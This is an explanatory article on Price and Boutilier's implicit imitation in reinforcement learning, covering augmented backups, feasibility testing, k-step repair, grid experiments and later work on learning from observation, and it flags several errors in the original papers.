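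### Spreading the values and choosing an action

The observer uses prioritized sweeping to choose which states to back up. After each of its own moves, it updates its model, backs up the state it has just left, and records how much that state's value changed. It then adds the state's predecessors to a queue, giving each a priority equal to the size of the change multiplied by the probability of moving from that predecessor to the changed state. If the value of $s$ has risen by 8, a state that leads to $s$ with probability 0.9 gets priority 7.2, and one that leads there with probability 0.1 gets 0.8. The observer backs up a fixed number of states from the front of the queue, and each change can add more predecessors.

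Implicit imitation changes this procedure in two ways. The observer uses augmented backups throughout, and it performs a round of them after each move by the mentor as well as after each of its own. This directs computation to the states the mentor visits, where the observer has good data and which may be worth visiting.

Price and Boutilier start all values at or below the lowest possible reward, which is zero in their simple examples. Once the mentor's path reaches a state the observer finds rewarding, the states along that path gain higher values than the states around them, which draws the observer toward them. If values started higher, unexplored states could look just as attractive.

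To choose an action, the observer uses the ε-greedy rule. If the confidence test favours the observer's own model, the greedy action, which it takes whenever it is not exploring, is its own best action. If the test favours the mentor, the observer should do what the mentor does, but it has to guess which action that is. It picks the one whose estimated outcomes look most like the mentor's:

$$\kappa_m(s) = \arg\min_a \Big\{ -\sum_t \Pr\nolimits_o(s,a,t)\,\log \Pr\nolimits_m(s,t) \Big\}$$

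Price and Boutilier describe this as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula is actually a cross-entropy. To get the divergence, one would have to subtract the entropy of $\Pr_o(s,a,\cdot)$, which measures how unpredictable the action is. Leaving it out favours predictable actions, sometimes over an exact match. For example, let the mentor reach state A with probability 0.6 and state B with probability 0.4:

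| Observer's action | Printed formula | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A with probability 0.6, B with 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A every time | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The printed rule chooses the second action. If B is worth 10 and A is worth nothing, that action never reaches B, the state that made the mentor's move attractive. The same formula appears in the 1999 paper, where it is also called Kullback–Leibler. The formula probably did little harm in the experiments, where all four moves are equally noisy. Away from walls and obstacles, the moves have the same entropy, so an observer with accurate models would choose the same move under either rule.

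When rewards depend on actions as well as states, the observer also uses the matching rule to estimate rewards. It assumes that the mentor's unseen action has the same reward as its own closest action. The 1999 paper also describes a way to imitate without transition models. A Q-learner could add a fictitious action to its table, standing for "whatever the mentor does", and update that action's Q-value from the mentor's moves.

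### Six grid experiments

Price and Boutilier tested the method on grids where an agent earns a reward for reaching a goal and then returns to its starting point. Agents can move north, south, east or west, but don't know at first which action moves them in which direction. Their priors treat all eight neighbouring cells and the current cell as equally likely outcomes. The mentor follows a good policy with about 1% random exploration. A control agent uses the same learning algorithm without a mentor, though not always the same exploration schedule. The main measure is the number of times an agent reached the goal in the previous 1,000 steps, usually averaged over ten runs.

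The basic test used a 10 by 10 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start and a reward of 1 for reaching it. One move in ten went in an unintended direction. The observer's rate of reaching the goal rose much sooner than the control agent's, because the control agent first had to explore the grid to build a model. Both agents ended with the same optimal values.

Price and Boutilier then varied the grid's size and the noise. On a 13 by 13 grid, which has 69% more cells, the observer's total gain over the control was larger. The exploration needed can grow quickly with the size of a grid, while the shortest path grows only in proportion to its side, so a mentor saves the observer more exploration on a larger grid. Raising the noise to 40% made the observer less able to act on what it had seen, and its advantage shrank but did not disappear.

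The third experiment was designed to mislead observers that rely on their priors. Four cells worth 5 each sat in the middle of the grid, enclosed by obstacles so that only a diagonal move could have reached them. No agent could move diagonally, but the priors gave such moves a small probability. A control agent soon learned that none of its own actions could reach the cells. An observer could keep assuming that the mentor's unknown action would, because the mentor walked around the outside and never provided evidence to the contrary. With $c = 0$, which switches the confidence test off, the observer consistently got stuck. With $c = 5$, it consistently escaped and did only slightly worse than the control.

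The largest gain came in a 25 by 25 maze with 286 obstacles. The best route was 133 steps long, with dead ends of up to 22 steps, and an optimal agent would reach the goal about six times per 1,000 steps. The observer had a reliable value function after about 20,000 steps, by which time the control agent had not reached the goal once. The control needed about 200,000 steps, and it then reached the goal only four times per 1,000 steps because it was still exploring heavily. In 1999, Price and Boutilier had put the control's figure at about 150,000, so the observer learned between seven and ten times faster. Part of the observer's higher goal rate comes from reducing exploration sooner, which Price and Boutilier report the control could not do without slowing its learning.

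In the fifth experiment, the mentor had a different start and goal from the observer, but its route included a shortcut that the observer could also use. The cells beside the shortcut sent any agent that entered them back to the start, so random exploration rarely got through and both learners first found a longer route. Until then, the mentor's moves were of little use to the observer, because it had not yet connected the far end of the shortcut to any reward. Once it had, it propagated value back through the shortcut along the mentor's moves, and its goal rate almost doubled. A mentor travelling the other way would not have helped unless the observer already knew that moves can be reversed.

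For the last experiment, Price and Boutilier extended the augmented backup to take the best value over several mentors at each state. Two mentors each covered only part of the route from the observer's start to its goal. The observer combined pieces of both mentors' routes with its own exploration and learned much faster than the control. It chose between the mentors by estimated value alone, so it could prefer a high estimate based on little data to a slightly lower one based on plenty.

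Price and Boutilier designed these small problems to show one mechanism at a time, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to what to expect elsewhere. The comparison also counts only the learner's own steps, not the mentor's. The observer does more computation per step than the control because it also performs backups for every mentor move it observes.

### Why the mentor should not change the final result

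Price and Boutilier argue informally that if the underlying algorithm would eventually find an optimal policy, it still will with implicit imitation. The mentor changes which action counts as greedy, but not how often the observer explores. With enough exploration, the observer tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its estimates approach the true probabilities. The mentor's action then matches one of the observer's own, so it adds nothing to the backup.

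This requires an environment where the observer can always return to every state, and an exploration rate that falls slowly enough. Suppose the observer explores with probability $1/n$ on its $n$th visit to a state. The expected number of exploratory choices there grows without limit. With probability $1/n^2$, the expected total is less than two, and the observer might never correct an early mistake. Price and Boutilier acknowledge that designers usually reduce exploration faster than the theory allows, to benefit sooner from what the mentor has shown, and an observer may then settle for a mentor's inferior policy.

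The argument also depends on the confidence test in states the mentor never visits. More exploration by the observer does not improve its estimate of the mentor's move there, so $c$ must be large enough for the observer's own evidence to override that estimate. The observer with $c = 0$ lacked this protection and stayed in the trap.

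## When the mentor has different abilities or misleads the learner

The confidence test protects an observer that has seen too little of the mentor's move, but not one that knows the move well and cannot make it. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the mentor goes from $s$ to a state worth 10 in nine of ten moves, but that none of the observer's actions has this effect and its best one is worth 3. After 100 observations, the mentor's move still has an estimated value of 8.1, and its lower bound with $c = 5$ has risen to about 6.8. Trying its own actions more often won't raise their value above 3. The test therefore keeps favouring the mentor's move, $s$ keeps its value of 8.1, and the observer keeps returning to $s$ even though it cannot make that move.

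Price and Boutilier point out that the observer can be extremely confident about the mentor in this situation, and correctly so. The mistake comes from the augmented backup, which assumes that one of the observer's actions matches the mentor's. This assumption can fail when the two have heterogeneous actions, so in 2001 Price and Boutilier added a feasibility test and $k$-step repair, which searches for detours.

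### Testing whether the observer can make the move

Before an augmented backup at $s$, the observer compares the mentor's outcome probabilities with those of each of its own actions. For an action $a$ and a possible next state $t$, it calculates how far apart the two estimates are, relative to their uncertainty:

$$z = \frac{|\Pr_o(s,a,t)-\Pr_m(s,t)|}{\sqrt{\dfrac{n_o(s,a,t)\,\sigma_o^2(s,a,t)+n_m(s,t)\,\sigma_m^2(s,t)}{n_o(s,a,t)+n_m(s,t)}}}$$

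The $n$'s are transition counts, and the $\sigma^2$'s are the variances of the two estimated probabilities. If $z$ exceeds a threshold $Z$ for any next state, the observer concludes that $a$ is not the mentor's action. If it rules out all of its own actions, it treats the mentor's move as infeasible and does an ordinary backup instead.

Comparing many next states increases the chance of a false alarm. The observer therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate $\alpha$ by the number of next states. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and five next states, each comparison has a permitted error rate of 0.01. Chebyshev's inequality then gives $Z = 10$, since $1/10^2 = 0.01$. Suppose the mentor has reached $t$ in 9 of 10 moves and the observer's action has reached it in 1 of 10. Under the standard variance formula, $z$ is 8.8, which is too low to rule the action out. If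 the counts are instead 18 of 20 and 2 of 20, $z$ is 12.2 and the observer rules the action out.

The 2003 paper prints a different equation for the threshold, $2\alpha = 1 - 1/Z^2$. With this equation, $Z$ falls from about 1.05 at $\alpha = 0.05$ to 1.01 at $\alpha = 0.01$, so requiring stronger evidence would lower the threshold. The equation is presumably a mistake.

Until it has enough samples, the observer assumes that it can make the mentor's move. Price and Boutilier call this assumption self-correcting because, if it inflates the value of $s$, the observer is drawn to $s$ and collects the samples required for the test.

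### Searching for a detour

Rejecting the mentor's move can hinder the observer's learning more than it should. The high value of $s$, and of all the states leading to it, may have depended on that one move. Without it, the observer falls back on its own poorly developed models, the values drop sharply, and it stops exploring in that direction. Yet there may be an easy detour. For example, a learner that cannot step east can still reach the same state by going north-east and then south.

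Price and Boutilier call such a detour a bridge. Sometimes the observer has already learned one by exploring nearby, and its own backups then carry value past the gap. The repair procedure checks for this and, if necessary, goes looking:

1. The observer searches its own model for a path of at most $k$ actions from $s$ to a later point on the mentor's route. If it finds one that is likely enough to succeed, it can safely stop using the mentor's value at $s$.
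2. If it finds none, it keeps the mentor's value for the time being, so that it will return to $s$. From there it takes a random walk of $k^2$ steps, which ends about $k$ steps away on average.
3. After $n$ walks without success, it marks the state as irreparable and drops the mentor's value there for good.

Limiting the search to $n$ attempts keeps it from affecting long-run convergence, but a very large $n$ can leave the observer stuck for so long that it does worse than a learner with no mentor. For a low-noise grid where each cell has eight neighbours, Price and Boutilier suggest an $n$ above $8k-4$, which is 20 when $k$ is 3. They call the random walk a naive strategy and suggest that a planned local search could replace it. The observer also does not learn from repeated failure that its abilities are very unlike the mentor's, and it starts a new search at each infeasible state.

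### Experiments with mismatched agents

The first experiment used an empty 10 by 10 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The mentor moved north, south, east or west. The learners could move only north, south, north-east or south-west, and 5% of their moves went astray. Without noise the mentor needs 18 moves and the learners need 27, so even a perfect learner reaches the goal less often than the mentor. With $k = 3$ and $n = 20$, the imitator with feasibility testing reached its best possible rate well before a control agent without a mentor. An imitator without feasibility testing had some early successes, but it kept getting stuck trying to copy impossible moves. The control agent started slowly but overtook this imitator in the long run.

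Price and Boutilier then gave all the agents the same compass moves but put obstacles in the learners' grid that were absent from the mentor's. A learner that moves into an obstacle stays where it is, so the same action has different effects for the learner and the mentor. The results followed the same pattern, and the imitator without the test stalled at cells where an obstacle blocked the mentor's route.

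A harder version in the 2003 paper blocked all but two of the cells on the mentor's path. The imitator with feasibility testing still learned slightly faster than the control, by building a separate route alongside the mentor's. It could do this because its priors gave some probability to moves from neighbouring cells onto the mentor's path, so value spread to those cells and formed a trail the learner could follow. Without feasibility testing, the imitator got stuck at a doorway, where the mentor's path led into a wall.

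In easy problems a learner often finds a detour by accident, so none of these grids shows what repair adds. Price and Boutilier therefore put a river three cells wide between the start and a goal worth 1. Each step in the river carried a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 0.6 on a direct crossing. The mentor crossed by moving east, which the learners could not do. Both imitators followed the mentor into the river and lost reward at first. The imitator without repair learned that the mentor's move was infeasible and then avoided the river, so it did not reach the goal. The imitator with repair kept searching despite the penalties until it found a bridge, then quickly reached the optimal solution. The control found the goal in only one of ten runs.

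The river experiment shows that repair can rescue a learner, but its designers knew that a short detour existed and set $k$ to 3. A learner in an unfamiliar environment would have to guess $k$ and $n$, and would waste effort on failed searches wherever no bridge exists.

### Where a mentor's example is useful

Most tasks need only a small part of the state space. Price and Boutilier call the states that an optimal policy can visit the relevant region, and expect the greatest gain when this region is a small share of the whole and the mentor stays inside it. They divide it by what the observer knows:

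- In the explored region, the observer's own experience has given it reliable models. Watching the mentor can still help it choose between two close options, but won't speed up learning much.
- In the augmented region, the observer has seen the mentor but has little experience of its own. It has good value estimates without knowing which actions to take.
- In the blind region, it has only its prior beliefs and has to explore at random.

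Imitation works best where the explored and augmented regions touch. Value from the mentor's route spreads quickly through the observer's accurate models, and the observer can go straight to the edge of the explored region and experiment there. A wrong guess may take it off the mentor's route and into the blind region. If moves are easy to reverse, it can go back and try again. Otherwise it may have to wait until the task restarts.

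A mentor that visits more states is therefore a better guide in a noisy environment, even if some of those visits are mistakes. Price and Boutilier cite a similar result from behavioural cloning, where Sammut and colleagues found in 1992 that clones of highly trained experts who covered few states were less reliable than clones of experts who made more mistakes.

The pattern of differences between the agents matters as well as their number. To measure it, Price and Boutilier call a state disputed if the mentor's optimal action there differs from the observer's. Fracture is the average distance from a disputed state to the nearest undisputed one:

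$$\Phi(\mathcal{S}) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D}\ \min_{t\in \mathcal{S}\setminus D} M(s,t)$$

$D$ is the set of disputed states, and $M(s,t)$ is the fewest steps in which the observer could get from $s$ to $t$. Five isolated disputed states give a fracture of 1. If the five instead form a corridor with undisputed states only at its ends, their distances to the nearest undisputed state are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and fracture is 1.8. In the corridor, the observer has to go further without useful guidance.

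To test the metric, Price and Boutilier built four scenarios in which the route to the goal repeatedly split into an upper and a lower branch of equal length. The mentor learned from its penalties to take the upper branches, while the observer's penalties made the lower ones better. They adjusted the penalties so that an ordinary learner would need about the same number of steps to find the best route in each scenario. The table gives the percentage of ten runs in which the observer found the best route. They left most of the other combinations untested to save computing time.

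| Rate | Fracture 0.5 | Fracture 1.7 | Fracture 3.5 | Fracture 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 60 | | | |
| **0.01** | 70 | | | |
| **0.005** | 90 | 0 | | |
| **0.001** | | 80 | | |
| **0.0005** | | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| **0.0001** | | 90 | 100 | 70 |
| **0.00005** | | | | 100 |
| **0.00001** | | | | 100 |

The paper labels the figures in the first column "initial exploration rate", but that would mean the observers that explored least did best, which contradicts its conclusion that higher fracture requires more exploration. The results make sense if the figures are rates at which exploration decays. If exploration shrinks by the given fraction at every step, it halves in about 14 steps at a rate of 0.05 and in about 69,000 steps at a rate of 0.00001.

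The fracture values are also inconsistent with the printed formula, which cannot give 0.5 because every disputed state is at least one step from an undisputed one. An average over all states, with undisputed ones counted as zero, could give 0.5, and it would fit the paper's remark that a long shared path keeps fracture low. The trend in the table is clear despite these errors, but it rests on four similar scenarios. Calculating fracture requires both agents' optimal policies, and the observer is still trying to learn its own. Fracture can help a researcher explain a result, but the observer cannot use it to choose a mentor in advance.

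### Settling for the mentor's policy

A mentor can also hold back a learner that can copy it perfectly. Suppose a goal worth 10 is six steps away by the mentor's route and four steps away by a route the learner has never seen used. With a discount of 0.9, the routes are worth 5.3 and 6.6, but a learner that spreads its prior evenly over nine next states values the unseen route at about 0.001. Only exploration can correct this estimate, and exploration may decline before the learner finds the better route.

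Price and Boutilier do not consider this bias a serious objection. When a problem is hard enough to call for imitation, they see no reason to expect the learner to find a better policy alone, and they prefer a workable policy to none. This reply is fair for the large maze, where learning alone was very slow, but weaker for the branching scenarios, which they had tuned so that an ordinary learner would find the best route unaided. They suggest that the designer's real decision is how much the learner should explore beyond what it needs to reconstruct the mentor's policy. That depends on how good the designer believes the mentor to be.

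### The Bayesian version

In their Bayesian version of 2003, Price and Boutilier replaced the yes-or-no tests with a gradual weighing of evidence.

An example with invented numbers illustrates one way to pool evidence. An observer has tried actions $a$ and $b$ four times each in the same state. Action $a$ led to state $t$ three times, and $b$ did so once. With a prior count of 1 for reaching $t$ and 1 for missing it, the estimated chance of reaching $t$ is 0.67 for $a$ and 0.33 for $b$. The observer then sees the mentor reach $t$ in nine of ten moves. If the mentor always takes one of these two actions and both were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes $a$ eleven times as likely as $b$ to be the mentor's action. The observer can therefore count the mentor's ten moves as evidence about $a$ with a weight of 11/12, which raises its estimate for $a$ to 0.80. In the earlier method, the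 mentor's record stays in a separate model and never improves the observer's estimates of its own actions.

Price and Boutilier report that the Bayesian model lets the learner explore more effectively when the learner can see the whole state. Price's thesis, *Accelerating reinforcement learning through imitation* (2002), also describes experiments in which the model combined mentor observations with prior knowledge and optimal exploration.

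### Relaxing the other assumptions

The original model stores a separate estimate for every state, which is impractical when states are very numerous or continuous. For such problems, Price and Boutilier proposed estimating values from similar past examples. The learner would rely on whichever agent's examples were closer to the current state. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses neural networks instead. Its method, DIIQN, can handle much larger state spaces and keeps the 2003 problem setting, in which the learner sees the expert's states but not its actions. An extension, HA-DIIQN, drops the assumption that the learner can reproduce the expert's actions.

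Learning from a demonstrator whose actions are hidden is now a research area of its own, usually called imitation learning from observation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, cites the 1999, 2001 and 2003 papers on implicit imitation, and *On Generalization and Distributional Update for Mimicking Observations with Adequate Exploration* (2025) cites adversarial, off-policy and offline methods for learning from observations. The adversarial approach trains one network to distinguish the expert's state changes from the learner's, and rewards the learner for changes that the network classifies as the expert's. The learner therefore doesn't need its own reward function, as it does in implicit imitation, but it takes on the expert's goal. Price and Boutilier's observer could learn from a mentor that had a different goal.

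Price and Boutilier proposed a different approach to unknown rewards, in which an observer learns how reward depends on features of its own states, then uses those features to estimate what the mentor's states would be worth to it. They also suggested combining implicit imitation with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, for cases where the observer's and mentor's goals are partly related.

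The model also assumes that the observer always sees the mentor's state. If it doesn't, it could maintain probabilities over where the mentor might be, using the same world model it uses to track itself. It would also have a reason to choose actions that keep the mentor in view, since the mentor is a source of information. The learner in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Heess and colleagues, 2019) sees another agent only through its effects on a shared environment, and doesn't build the explicit mentor model that is central to implicit imitation.

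Sometimes the expert sees more than the learner. A driver who can see ice on a bridge crosses only when the road is clear, but a learner that cannot see ice may conclude that crossing is always safe. Price and Boutilier cite a 1997 warning by Scheffer, Greiner and Darken that learning from such perfectly informed experts can be disastrous. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for learners that have demonstrations but no reward signal. It drops the assumptions that the reward function is known and that expert and learner observe the same things.

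The assumption that the agents do not affect one another is harder to relax, because the observer relies on it to treat its task as an ordinary MDP. Price and Boutilier give the example of two mobile agents trying to avoid each other. An imitator could watch how the mentor handles an encounter, then imagine the roles reversed. The mentor's behaviour could also reveal a convention, such as always passing on the right, that solves a coordination problem. Learning conventions this way would suit agents like the language-model programs that Hayler and colleagues studied, which failed to coordinate because each followed a sensible convention that the other did not share.

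When agents interact, an agent that is being watched may have to consider what its actions reveal as well as what they achieve. Price and Boutilier note that a competitor may want to disguise its intentions, while a teacher may want to make the purpose of its actions obvious. They left this problem for future work, though Price presented initial extensions to games in which agents interact.

Later work on competitive games uses imitation to predict opponents. In *Mimicking To Dominate*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) train a model to anticipate opponents' next moves when their actions are hidden, so that the learner is less uncertain about how the game will unfold. This work drops the assumption that the learner and the agents it observes do not interact. The learner watches the other agents because their choices affect its own results.
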